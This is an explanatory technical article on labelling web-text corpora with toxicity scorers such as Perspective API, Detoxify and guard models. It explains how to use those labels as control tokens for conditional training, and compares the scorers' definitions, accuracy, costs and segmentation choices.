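# Labelling text corpora with learned scorers to train controllable language models

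## What it means to train a text generator on scored text

A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text and generates new text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time according to those probabilities. Developers obtain the probabilities by training the model on a corpus, a large collection of documents that today comes mostly from the web. Controllable generation lets the user influence what kind of text the model produces, such as how polite or formal it is and whether it contains insults or personal data. One way to do this is to run an automatic scorer over the corpus before training, mark each passage according to its score, and train the model on the marked text.

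### What a language model takes from its corpus

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, give the goal of training in its standard form. A text x is a sequence of tokens x₁ to xₙ, and the model learns the probability of the whole sequence as a product of next-token probabilities:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training raises the probability of the token that came next in the corpus, and repeats this billions of times. It penalizes the model as much for failing to predict an insult as for failing to predict a line of a recipe. By this measure, a model that generates insults less often than they appear in its corpus is a worse model.

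So the amount of unwanted text in the corpus matters a great deal. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured toxicity in both the training corpus and the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It counted a text as toxic if the Perspective API, Google's toxicity scoring service, scored it 0.5 or more. About 4.3% of the documents in the training corpus were toxic by this measure. When GPT-2 generated text without a prompt, a batch of 25 samples contained at least one toxic sample 33% of the time, which works out to roughly 1.6% of single samples. The corpus figure is for whole web pages and the output figure is for snippets of up to 20 tokens, so the two agree only in order of magnitude.

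A controlled experiment gives better evidence of cause. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a small model, Olmo-1B, on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus a growing share of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules. The models' output grew more toxic as the 4chan share rose from 0 to 20%. On prompts taken from Gehman and colleagues, the toxicity score was 31 out of 100 with no 4chan posts and 46 with a 10% share. The models therefore produced more unwanted text when trained on more of it, but the increase was only loosely proportional, and even the model trained without 4chan posts produced some toxic text.

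The other influence is the prompt, since every next-token probability depends on the tokens before it. Gehman and colleagues gave GPT-2 the first halves of real sentences from the web and generated 25 continuations of each. At least one continuation was toxic for 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the non-toxic ones. Careful wording of the prompt therefore helps, but it gives only weak control over the output.

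### One sentence through the pipeline

Conditional training gives firmer control over the text a model generates. An *attribute* is the property of text to be controlled, such as toxicity. A *scorer* is a trained classifier or fixed program that gives a piece of text a number for that attribute. A *label* is the category assigned from that number, usually with a threshold. A *control token* is a special symbol that represents the label and precedes the text during training.

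Suppose a web page in the corpus contains the sentence "Only an idiot would park there." A program first splits the page into *segments*, the units to be scored. Here, each sentence is one segment. The scorer gives this sentence 0.84 for toxicity, which is above the developer's threshold of 0.5, so the program labels it "bad" and inserts the control token for "bad" directly before it. The next sentence, "The hydrant is on the left," scores 0.02 and gets the token for "good".

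Training then runs as usual. The model has to predict "idiot" after "Only an" with the bad token in its context, and "hydrant" after "The" with the good token in its context. Over millions of sentences, it learns to associate insults with the bad token and ordinary talk with the good one. Generation doesn't use the scorer; the user, or more often the software around the model, supplies the good token, and the model continues with the sort of text that followed that token in training.

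*Conditional training* is ordinary next-token training on text that carries control tokens. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested the version with one token for good text and one for bad in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. The only change to the formula above is that the control token c is added to the tokens after the bar, so the model learns p(x | c) instead of p(x).

The scorer has to be automatic because there is too much text for human annotators to label. Gehman and colleagues had at least 80 GB to score, and corpora have grown a good deal since. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a pool of about 1.15 trillion tokens in which a classifier assigned every document one of six severity levels.

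### What the model inherits

Bayes' rule gives the distribution that a perfectly trained model would generate from after the good token:

p(text | good) = p(text) × P(good | text) / P(good)

Here p(text) is the probability of the text in the whole corpus, which is what an ordinary language model learns. The term p(good | text) is the probability that this text carries the good label, and p(good) is the share of the corpus with that label. Because p(good) is the same for every text, it only makes the probabilities add up to one.

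Suppose 96% of the corpus carries the good label. After the good token, a kind of text that always gets the label becomes about 1.04 times as common (1/0.96), and a kind that gets it one time in ten becomes about a tenth as common (0.1/0.96). Most of what the model generates hardly changes.

A fixed scorer and threshold determine whether a text gets the good label, so P(good | text) is either 1 or 0. The formula then describes the corpus with every flagged text removed. If the labels apply to whole documents, a perfect conditional model and a perfect model trained on the cleaned corpus would generate the same distribution of text. Real models are imperfect, and the two methods differ in practice because the conditional model can also learn grammar, facts and vocabulary from the flagged documents.

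The formula takes P(good | text) from the scorer, not from whether the text is really toxic, so the model learns the scorer's judgement, including its mistakes. A harmless phrase that the classifier flags becomes rarer after the good token, while a slur that it misses because of an unusual spelling stays at full frequency. Such mistakes can be very common within a category. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports that when samples of its flagged documents were annotated again, 85% of those at the fourth of the six levels and 98% of those at the fifth received a lower score than the classifier had given them.

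### Corpus, objective or sampling step

Conditional training and *filtering*, which removes text based on its score, both change the training corpus. A developer can also leave the corpus alone and change the training objective. In unlikelihood training, for example, the objective raises the probability of each token in well-scored segments, as usual, but lowers it in badly scored ones.

The remaining place to intervene is the sampling step, where software picks each token using the trained model's probabilities. Methods that intervene here apply Bayes' rule one token at a time. In *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction* (2022), the plain language model provides the prior probability of each candidate token, an attribute classifier provides the likelihood, and an exponent on the likelihood sets how strongly the classifier counts.

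The classifier has to rate a text that does not exist yet. An exact answer requires a sum over all possible continuations, and *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) notes that their number grows exponentially with length. To avoid this sum, the classifier in *FUDGE* (2021) predicts from an unfinished text whether the completed one will have the attribute. *GeDi* (2020) derives its estimate from a second language model, trained with control codes, by comparing that model's predictions under opposite codes.

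Such methods avoid a new training run but can slow down every use of the model. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) uses a classifier to adjust the model's internal activations during generation. Gehman and colleagues needed 14 seconds per continuation with this method, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2. By contrast, conditional training adds almost no computation during generation, but a new attribute or threshold requires labelling and training again.

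### From film reviews to learned scorers

In the early work, the labels did not come from a learned scorer. Ficler and Goldberg (2017), in *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, collected about a million film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, split them into 2.77 million sentences and labelled each sentence for six attributes. Two labels, the grade and whether the reviewer was a professional, came from the site's own records. The other four came from simple rules. A sentence counted as personal if it contained "I" or "my", and as descriptive if at least 35% of its part-of-speech tags were adjectives. Word lists determined the theme, and a token count determined the length. The principle is the same as with learned scorers, although Ficler and Goldberg fed the labels to the network as a vector at every step instead of as a token in the text.

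Giving the model the labels lowered its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on unseen sentences from 24.4 to 23.3, and giving it the wrong value for "personal" raised perplexity to 27.5. When Ficler and Goldberg asked for personal sentences, 100% of the output qualified, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the same rule graded the output and labelled the training text. Human judges could tell "professional" sentences from "non-professional" ones in 72.1% of pairs, and positive from negative in 86.3%. The sentiment labels were imperfect because each sentence took the grade of its whole review, and a favourable review may contain a negative sentence. Ficler and Goldberg thought this might explain some of the failures. If so, the model inherited errors from its labels, as the identity predicts.

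Ficler and Goldberg also trained separate models, each on only the sentences that fitted a given request. The separate model sometimes predicted better than the conditioned model when a request had few requirements and many matching sentences, but not once added requirements had shrunk its training set. The conditioned model could also combine labels it had never seen together. To test this, they removed all 75,421 sentences that were both personal and about the plot, retrained the model and requested that combination. All the generated sentences were personal and 82.4% were about the plot, compared with 97.8% about the plot when no sentences had been removed.

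Two years later, Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce applied the idea to a model with 1.63 billion parameters, trained on 140 GB of text. Most of their control codes recorded where a text came from: Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg, Amazon reviews, one of 45 Reddit forums, or the web address of the page. Such codes take no extra work to obtain, since whoever downloads a page already has its address. They also strongly affect what the model writes. Given the opening "A knife", it produced a horror story under the code for horror and a satisfied customer's product review under the code for reviews.

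A control code that records a text's source captures only what that source reveals about the text. *BOLD* (2021) traces the general-sounding "Opinion" code to a single subreddit, r/changemyview. *Plug and Play Language Models* found no matching code for two of its seven topics, the military and space. Toxicity is even harder to capture this way, because no website contains all of it or is free of it. When Gehman and colleagues generated 25 continuations for each non-toxic prompt, CTRL produced at least one toxic continuation for 44% of the prompts with its Wikipedia code and 50% with its code for general web text.

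A learned scorer extends the method to properties that no source records. Niu and Bansal (2018) had already done this for politeness in *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data*. They could not use word lists, because whether "please" is polite depends on its position in the sentence and the words around it. Instead, they trained a classifier on requests from Wikipedia and the question site StackExchange, used it to score film dialogue, and prefixed each training example with a politeness label scaled by the classifier's score. The trained model could then produce polite, neutral or rude replies on demand. Human raters found the polite replies more polite and did not find the dialogue worse.

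Gehman and colleagues tried toxicity tokens on GPT-2 in 2020. Their study is instructive because they used the Perspective API to score the candidate prompts, label the training text and grade the results. A systematic error in the API could therefore go unnoticed through all three stages.

### The decisions, in order

Anyone who runs such a pipeline has to settle the following, roughly in this sequence:

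1. Which attribute to control, and which scorer measures it well enough.
2. How large a segment to score, and where to set the threshold that turns scores into labels.
3. How many labels to check by hand, and what rate of error to accept.
4. Whose writing the scorer flags by mistake, and what to do about it.
5. How to test the finished model. It is best to fix this before training, and to include some measure other than the scorer that made the labels.
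6. How to train: from scratch or from an existing model, with how much of the text tagged, and for one attribute or several.
7. Whether to keep the flagged text under its tag or remove it. In the experiments of *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), filtering out toxic text made a model generate less of it but also made the model worse at recognising it. Li and colleagues argue that developers should treat the choice of training data as an empirical question, and judge it by the model that comes out after all later stages of training.

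## Choosing the attribute and the scorer

A learned scorer learns to reproduce the answers its annotators gave to a particular question, so choosing a scorer means choosing that question. The attribute's name is a poor guide to what the question was. For example, two classifiers that both return a "toxicity" score may have learned from annotators who followed different instructions.

### What counted as toxic

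Much of the research on toxic output relies on the Perspective API. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. A comment has to meet both conditions. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, compared this definition with the annotation scheme, which Google Jigsaw has partly published. Under the scheme, annotators could call a comment toxic if it met either condition.

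Suppose out of 100 comments, ten are rude, eight are likely to drive somebody away, and five are both. Five are toxic under the public definition and thirteen under the annotation scheme. The extra eight are five rude comments that are unlikely to drive anyone away, such as friends swearing at each other over a football match, and three civil ones that are likely to. A developer who relied on the public definition would expect the "bad" token to mark only hostility serious enough to end a conversation, but it would also mark the football talk, which would then become rarer after the "good" token.

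This mismatch may not affect all of Jigsaw's data. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, was trained on comments that Jigsaw released for public competitions. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) quotes the definition behind its labels, which again joins the two conditions. But that definition concerns a comment "somewhat likely to make you leave", so annotators had to report their own reaction instead of predicting someone else's. Google Cloud also has a separate moderation service, documented in *Moderate text*, whose "toxic" category covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable content and omits the clause about leaving.

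### Whether toxic text drives people away

There is a fair case for leaving toxicity out. *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (Avalle, Di Marco et al., 2024) analysed about 500 million comments from eight platforms. It divided long threads into equal stretches and tracked both the share of comments that Perspective scored above 0.6 and participation, defined as the number of different users divided by the number of comments. Participation usually fell as a conversation went on, while toxicity stayed roughly flat, and the correlation between them followed no consistent pattern across the datasets. Participation also fell in much the same way in toxic and non-toxic threads. The data leave out anyone who read a thread and left without commenting, so this isn't a complete test.

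Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues provide firmer evidence from an experiment in which 742 social media users installed a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid all text that Detoxify scored above 0.3, which was 7% of the posts, comments and replies on their screens. Over six weeks, these users spent 1.3 minutes a day less on Facebook than the control group, a drop of about 9%, and a combined index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. The effect is small, but it runs against the definition because people stayed longer when the toxic text was visible. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 participants, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. These results don't show that people enjoyed the toxic text, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues distinguish engagement from welfare.

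The best evidence for the clause is a study of Wikipedia. *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier, 2023) examined 57 million comments on the personal talk pages of 8.5 million editors. It compared editors who had received a toxic comment with similarly active editors who had received an ordinary one. Over the next 100 days, the first group lost between 0.3 and 1.9 more active days, depending on the language edition. Newcomers who got a toxic comment after their first or second edit were 1.8 times less likely to continue. This is an association, and a quarrel elsewhere on the site could have caused both the toxic comment and the editor's departure.

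The findings are compatible if the effect depends on who is reading. A comment on an editor's own talk page is aimed at that editor, while someone scrolling through Facebook is mostly an onlooker. An insult may well drive off its target and hold everybody else's attention. In that case, a scorer given only the text cannot predict whether a comment will make "someone" leave. Most of a pretraining corpus also consists of web pages with no discussion to leave. A Perspective score is best read as an estimate of how rude the text would seem to the sort of people who annotated Perspective's training data.

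### How Perspective worked and why researchers used it

Programs sent text to Perspective and received a score between 0 and 1 for each attribute they requested. Its model was trained on comments that people had rated. Jigsaw has released some of its comment collections, including about 2 million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017, and about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, rated by 5,000 crowd-workers. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the multilingual model was trained on 38 million records and covered 18 languages.

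They count six main attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack and threat. Perspective's own page also lists sexually explicit text. According to the documentation of the *perspective package*, software for calling the service, the models for insult, profanity, threat and identity attack were experimental, with less training data and testing than the main toxicity model. Severe toxicity reacted much less than toxicity to friendly swearing, so it better suits a developer who wants to leave the football talk alone. Jigsaw gave each attribute a one-sentence definition but never explained how the attributes relate or whether they cover everything that toxicity includes.

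The service scored each text without considering the speaker, the person addressed or the preceding comment, so "you're insane" got the same score whether it came from a stranger or a friend. Jigsaw found in one study that a significant subset of toxicity judgements could flip when annotators didn't see the context, though adding context did not make classifiers more accurate. The score also could not be read directly as a frequency in real text, and it was based on only the first 501 characters.

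Researchers adopted Perspective largely because it was easy to use and free. It answered in about a tenth of a second, needed no preprocessing, and Jigsaw raised the quota on request. Its launch in 2017 was also well timed, because that year Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content, and demand suddenly rose for moderation at a scale that human moderators couldn't manage. Google's name helped, as did Jigsaw's collaboration with the Wikimedia Foundation and its habit of publishing data. Once RealToxicityPrompts and HELM, a large suite of language-model tests, used Perspective, anyone who wanted comparable results had to use it too.

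Lucy Vasserman of Jigsaw said in an interview for Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that the team had built the tool for conversations between people. But by the time of the interview, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to test their models' output and reduce harmful training data.

Hartmann and colleagues measured this shift with a survey of 241 papers. Eighteen were critiques of the tool, and the other 223 divide as follows:

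| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| A system to test, as a baseline for toxicity or hate-speech detection | 83 |
| Grading the output of language models, or flagging inputs meant to provoke them | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in online discussion, for social science | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |

Of the 223 papers, 140 used Perspective as their measuring instrument, so any error in it passed into their results. The survey is part of a position paper arguing for tools owned by the research community, and its critical tone should be read with that in mind. Hartmann and colleagues themselves concede that Jigsaw's openness made its faults easier to document than those of closed competitors.

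### The closure and the archive of scores

Perspective API ends on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the company would take requests for access and for larger quotas only until February 2026, and that it will not help directly with migration. The announcement mentions other tools inspired by Perspective but does not recommend one. A project that starts now therefore needs another scorer, and researchers who have finished one have little time left to score any text they may need later. Reproducing older scores was already a problem, because Jigsaw had retrained the model several times without letting users request an earlier version. One update changed thousands of labels in RealToxicityPrompts.

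Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 public datasets. The archive contains record identifiers, scores and query details but not the texts, which users have to fetch from the original datasets, and some may no longer be available. A developer can use the archive to check how much a new scorer's results differ from Perspective's on the same texts. The archive can't score a new corpus or a new model's output, and Hartmann and colleagues advise using it only as a fixed reference for historical comparison.

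### The replacements

Some candidates, such as Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation endpoint, work much like Perspective. They take text and return a score for each of several fixed categories. The others are guard models, which are language models trained to check conversations with a chatbot. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma take a written policy as part of their input and report whether a message breaks it. Alibaba's Qwen Team describes its own guard model, Qwen3Guard, in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025).

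| Scorer | What it measures | Unit of text | Languages | Cost and weights | Fixing the version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API (until the end of 2026) | Jigsaw's toxicity and related attributes | One short text | 18 | Free; closed | Not possible |
| Detoxify | Jigsaw's toxicity labels | One comment | 7 | Free to run; open | Keep a copy of the weights |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 13 fixed categories | One submitted text | Multilingual | Free; closed | Not with the "latest" alias, whose model may change |
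| Llama Guard | Whatever the written policy forbids | A user's prompt or a model's response | 8 in version 3 | Free to run; open | Keep the weights and the policy text |
| ShieldGemma | Whatever the written policy forbids | A user's prompt or a model's response | Mainly English | Free to run; open | Keep the weights and the policy text |
| Qwen3Guard | Nine risk categories at three levels of severity | A prompt, a response or a single token | 119 | Free to run; open | Keep the weights and the instructions |

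Running a free scorer still requires paying for hardware, and over a whole corpus that cost can determine which scorer to use. Detoxify is a small classifier. Qwen3Guard comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest ShieldGemma has 27 billion.

Detoxify is closest to Perspective in what it measures, which makes it convenient for continuing older work, but it has similar faults. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent, and it may be biased against vulnerable minorities. Guard models let developers write their own definition, which might avoid the problems with Perspective's. However, the definition then depends on a prompt, and Hartmann and colleagues point out that people track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its models. They conclude that no available classifier has both a fixed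 version and a clear definition of what it measures.

Guard models are not well suited to labelling toxicity. Qwen3Guard, for example, has no toxicity category. Its "unethical acts" category covers insults and offensive language, but also discrimination, defamation, extremism and misinformation. Control tokens based on this category would teach the generator a much broader attribute than rudeness.

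### How well the scorers agree with people

Most comparisons use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of texts flagged by the scorer that people also flagged. Because it is a harmonic mean, both must be high for the F1 score to be high. A perfect score is 1, or 100 when reported as a percentage.

Perspective does badly when the human labels stand for something other than toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 test on tweets by members of the US Congress that human coders had marked for political incivility, where Perspective's best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. They also cite a 2025 test of hate-speech detection in realistic conditions, where Perspective performed very poorly but still beat the academic models. Some of this failure comes from using Perspective to measure something it wasn't designed to measure. Agreement is limited even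 on toxicity itself. In an older study, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, only half of the participants agreed when Perspective rated content 90% likely to be toxic.

Detoxify's published results look far better. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report an area under the curve of 0.986 on the data of Jigsaw's 2018 competition, which means that a randomly chosen toxic comment has a 98.6% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Jigsaw's annotators labelled that data, so the figure shows that Detoxify learned their judgements well, but not whether those judgements suit another purpose.

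The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* presents the broadest recent comparison of guard models, using public datasets of prompts and responses. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" level between safe and unsafe, which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. The largest version's scores depend heavily on whose labels are taken as correct. On Aegis, a test set with a strict policy, it reaches an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation set, it reaches 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode.

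This also affects the headline result. The Qwen Team reports an average F1 of 90.0 for its largest model on English prompts, ahead of every rival. That average uses the better mode on each test set, which a developer with unlabelled text couldn't identify. With a single mode throughout, the reported scores average about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, an earlier open model. On English responses, the model keeps its lead with strict mode alone, averaging 83.6 compared with 79.9 for the best rival, WildGuard.

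The most relevant test for toxicity is RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts derived from RealToxicityPrompts. On its English part, Llama Guard 3 scores 50.0 and the newer Llama Guard 4 only 37.6. ShieldGemma's largest version scores 76.1, and Qwen3Guard's scores 92.1 in strict mode and 74.8 in loose mode. Llama Guard probably scores poorly because its standard policy covers dangerous requests more than rudeness. A newer and larger scorer can therefore be a worse choice if it was designed to detect something other than the chosen attribute. None of these tests used ordinary web pages, so a developer still has to check the scorer on the corpus to be labelled.

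### Labels for single tokens

Qwen3Guard also has a streaming version, which classifies each token as a chatbot produces it. This could be useful for labelling a corpus because it could show where the unwanted text starts. Human annotators struggle to label individual tokens consistently, so the Qwen Team derived the token labels from labels for whole responses.

The procedure starts with a response already marked unsafe or controversial. For every token i, it takes the text up to and including that token, called the prefix. Several language models then continue the prefix in different ways, and these continuations are the *rollouts*. The ordinary version of Qwen3Guard classifies each completed response. The prefix passes the first test for unsafe text if

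(number of completions classified unsafe or controversial) / (number of completions) ≥ 0.85

The team chose 85% because it agreed well with human annotations in a pilot experiment.

Used alone, this test would label harmless tokens as unsafe, because a model may continue a harmless opening in a harmful direction, especially if the user's request was harmful. So a larger model, Qwen3-235B, is given only the prefix and judges whether it is unsafe as it stands, without guessing what comes next. The boundary is the first token at which the rollouts reach 85% and the judge also finds the prefix unsafe. That token and all later ones receive the label of the whole response, and all earlier tokens are labelled safe.

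In the reply "Thanks for asking. Only an idiot would park there.", the boundary falls on "idiot". Many continuations of "Only an" are harmless ("Only an hour is allowed"), so fewer than 85% of the rollouts from that point contain an insult. After "idiot", nearly all of them do, and the insult is also in the text given to the judge.

To check the trained classifier, annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 responses. In nearly 86% of them, the classifier's first flagged token fell inside that sentence. The task was harder when the response included the model's written reasoning. In about 67% of such cases, the classifier found the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens.

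The boundary rule is a drawback for a pretraining corpus, because one insult in the second paragraph of a long web page would put the "unsafe" label on all the harmless paragraphs after it. The rule suits a chatbot, where the software can stop the reply at the first unsafe token. A developer who wants fine-grained labels would do better to score each sentence separately, or at least to reset the classifier at every paragraph.

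### Attributes that a program can check

Some attributes can be scored without annotators. In their 2023 work on good and bad tokens, Korbak and colleagues also controlled Python style and personal data. They scored style with pycodestyle, a program that checks code against PEP 8, Python's official style guide. Violations include lines longer than 79 characters and missing spaces after commas. The score was the number of violations per character. It measures the attribute almost directly, because PEP 8 consists largely of rules that a program can apply. The same code always gets the same score, and anyone who doubts a label can look up the rule.

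Personal data is a harder case. Korbak and colleagues used Scrubadub, which detects email addresses, phone numbers, credit card numbers and similar items, mostly by their form. Pattern matching can identify a phone number, but not whether it belongs to a private person or a shop. It also misses descriptions like "the dentist's widow above the bakery in Elm Street", which may identify someone. The corresponding category in Qwen3Guard covers the *unauthorized* disclosure of sensitive information. This is closer to what people worry about, but deciding what is unauthorized requires judgement that pattern matching can't provide. Patterns are enough if the aim is to stop a model from reciting phone numbers, but they are only a first pass at protecting privacy more broadly.

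Fixed programs are also cheap and simple to keep. A developer can store one with the corpus and run it again in ten years.

### Training a small scorer on a large model's labels

When no existing scorer fits and no program can measure the attribute, a developer can have a large language model label a sample and train a small classifier to predict those labels. The classifier can then label the entire corpus, which would be too expensive with the large model, because it needs only a fraction of the computation per page.

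FineWeb-Edu, which Hugging Face released in 2024, is the best-known example. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored about 450,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5, using a prompt that described what earned each point. Hugging Face then trained a single linear layer to predict these scores from the output of an existing model, left unchanged, that has roughly 100 million parameters and turns text into a vector of numbers. They ran this classifier over a corpus of 15 trillion tokens and kept the pages that scored 3 or more, about 1.3 trillion tokens. On pages set aside for testing, the classifier reached an F1 of about 0.82 at that threshold. Because the test labels also came from Llama, this result shows how well the classifier reproduced Llama's scores, not whether a teacher would find the pages useful.

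The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows how to add that missing check. Its 1.19 million training examples include human-annotated and synthetic ones. The team labelled the unlabelled examples by a vote among several Qwen models, using a small manually annotated sample as the reference. The resulting safety labels had an F1 above 0.9 against human annotations. The team also split the data into halves and used models trained on one half to correct the labels of the other, which raised average scores by about 0.5 to 1 point.

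The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard is a good choice for scoring an English corpus, since it comes within two points of the 8-billion version on English text. It may not be good enough for a multilingual corpus, because on 30 less common languages in RTP-LX the score falls from 83.9 to 72.2 in strict mode.

Two problems are easy to overlook. First, the mix of training examples can shift the scorer's boundary between labels before the developer sets a threshold. The Qwen Team found that doubling the proportion of safe examples made its classifier more permissive, so that some borderline texts moved from unsafe to safe. Second, good average agreement can hide poor results on particular kinds of text. Jigsaw reports that models distilled from large language models often have such hidden problems, especially identity-based bias. The inflated upper severity levels in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*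 show why rare categories need a separate check.

### A selection procedure

1. Write the attribute down as a question for an annotator, and choose every "and" and "or" deliberately. Then have two or three people answer it for a couple of dozen borderline segments from the corpus. If they keep disagreeing for the same reason, the question probably contains two attributes.
2. Try to answer the question with a fixed program. If a rule decides nearly all the borderline cases correctly, use it and skip to step 7.
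3. Otherwise, look for a classifier whose annotators answered a similar question. Read the annotation instructions if they are public, since the product page may differ from them. For rudeness in English, Detoxify is a reasonable first candidate. Guard models are better suited to dangerous requests.
4. Strike out any scorer that may change or close before the project ends, and any that costs too much to run over the whole corpus. With a guard model, save the policy prompt along with the weights.
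5. Have people label a few hundred segments of the corpus without seeing the scores, and compare the remaining candidates on precision and recall. Include plenty of segments on which the candidates disagree, because the others reveal little about which one to choose.
6. If none of them is good enough, have a large model label a sample, with the question from step 1 as its prompt, and train a small classifier on the result. Test it on the human labels from step 5.
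7. Reserve a different measure for grading the finished generator. For a learned scorer, this means one that rests on a separate annotation effort, or human judges. Detoxify and Perspective don't make an independent pair, since both learned from Jigsaw's annotations.

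## Scoring the corpus, setting labels and checking them

After choosing a scorer, the developer runs it over the whole corpus and turns each score into a label. The code for this is short, but it is harder to know what a score of, say, 0.7 means for a particular corpus. The meaning depends partly on how much text the scorer receives at a time.

### How much text to score at a time

Scorers work best on text that resembles their training data. Detoxify was trained mostly on short comments, so Korbak and colleagues used spaCy, a language-processing program, to split 1.95 million documents into sentences, and scored each sentence separately. They scored Python code line by line, although whether a line breaks the style guide can depend on the lines above it.

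Short segments also suit toxicity scoring because toxicity tends to be concentrated in a few words. Gehman and colleagues cut sentences of about 24 tokens in half and scored both halves. The two scores were slightly anti-correlated (r = −0.08), so they concluded that the toxicity was usually in only one half.

A page's score has to combine such a phrase with everything around it. Suppose a page has 40 sentences, with one insult that scores 0.84 and 39 harmless sentences that score 0.02 each. The mean is 0.04, so the page would not be flagged at a threshold of 0.5. Using the highest sentence score instead would label the whole page toxic, including the 39 harmless sentences. It would also increase false positives. If a scorer wrongly flags 5% of harmless sentences and its mistakes are independent, it would flag about 87% of harmless 40-sentence pages (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). When Korbak and colleagues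 filtered whole documents, they used the mean, with a toxicity threshold below 0.001.

Documents may also be longer than the scorer can handle. Perspective, for example, has a limit of 501 characters. OWTC, the open copy of GPT-2's training corpus, holds 38 GB in about 8 million documents, an average of roughly 4,750 characters each. If a developer submitted a document of that length whole, the score would cover only about the first tenth. Gehman and colleagues released scores for every OWTC document and for shorter spans, but they did not explain in their paper how they submitted the long documents. If they sent them whole, and the limit already applied in 2020, the scores for those documents describe only their openings. If they cut them up, the scores depend on how they combined the results for the pieces. Open classifiers have limits too, often 512 tokens, so it is best to cut long documents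 before scoring and to record how they were cut.

However, a scorer can mislabel a sentence taken out of context. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective labelled counterspeech, which is meant to oppose hateful remarks, as hateful. Splitting a text into sentences could make this worse, because a quoted insult and the reply to it may end up in different segments. Sentence splitters also work badly on the menus, tables and lists that fill many web pages.

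Another option is to cut the text into chunks of a fixed length, for example 64 tokens. This needs no sentence splitter, works in any language and produces inputs of equal size for the hardware. But the cuts fall in the middle of sentences, so they can separate an insult from the word that makes it insulting, and harmless text in the same chunk as an insult gets the same label.

For toxicity in ordinary prose, scoring by sentence is the better default. It makes sense to join very short sentences to a neighbour and cut very long ones to fit the scorer's limit. Sentence scores are also more flexible, because a program can combine them into a page score later but cannot recover them from one. Korbak and colleagues found that control tokens worked substantially better on segments than on whole documents.

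### What scoring costs

By a common approximation, running a model with N parameters over D tokens takes about 2ND arithmetic operations, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Training takes about 6ND, since working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much as the run itself. The cost of scoring relative to training is therefore

2 × N(scorer) × D / (6 × N(generator) × D) = N(scorer) / (3 × N(generator))

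Korbak and colleagues used a 124-million-parameter version of Detoxify to score 3.32 billion tokens, then trained generators of the same size on them. By this approximation, scoring took 8.2 × 10¹⁷ operations and one training run took 2.5 × 10¹⁸, so scoring added a third to the compute needed for training. For a 3-billion-parameter generator trained on the same tokens, it would have added 1.4%.

Guard models are much larger, which changes the picture:

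| Scorer | Cost relative to training a 124M generator | 3B generator | 70B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify, 124M | 33% | 1.4% | 0.06% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 161% | 6.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 22 times | 89% | 3.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 27B | 73 times | 3 times | 13% |

The actual work will differ from these estimates. A guard model must process its instructions with each segment, so putting a 300-token policy before a 20-token sentence multiplies the work by 16, unless the software processes the policy once and reuses the result. But the corpus needs to be scored only once, even though training may go over it several times, and later training runs can use the same scores.

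With a web service, the limit is the number of requests. At 100 characters per sentence, OWTC contains about 380 million sentences. Perspective takes a tenth of a second per request, so scoring the sentences one at a time would take 440 days. Scoring a corpus this way therefore requires many simultaneous requests and a quota that allows them.

The raw score of every segment is worth storing, along with its position in the corpus and the scorer's version, because the developer can then change the threshold in minutes. A developer who stored only "good" and "bad" would have to score the corpus again. At four bytes each, the scores for 380 million sentences take up about 1.5 GB.

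### From scores to labels

A fixed threshold is the simplest rule. With the threshold of 0.5 that Gehman and colleagues used, the following shares were toxic:

| Corpus | Unit | Scored 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| OWTC | Document | 2.1% |
| OpenAI's WebText, used to train GPT-2 | Document | 4.3% |
| BooksCorpus, used to train GPT-1 | Sentence (sample of 100,000) | 9.1% |

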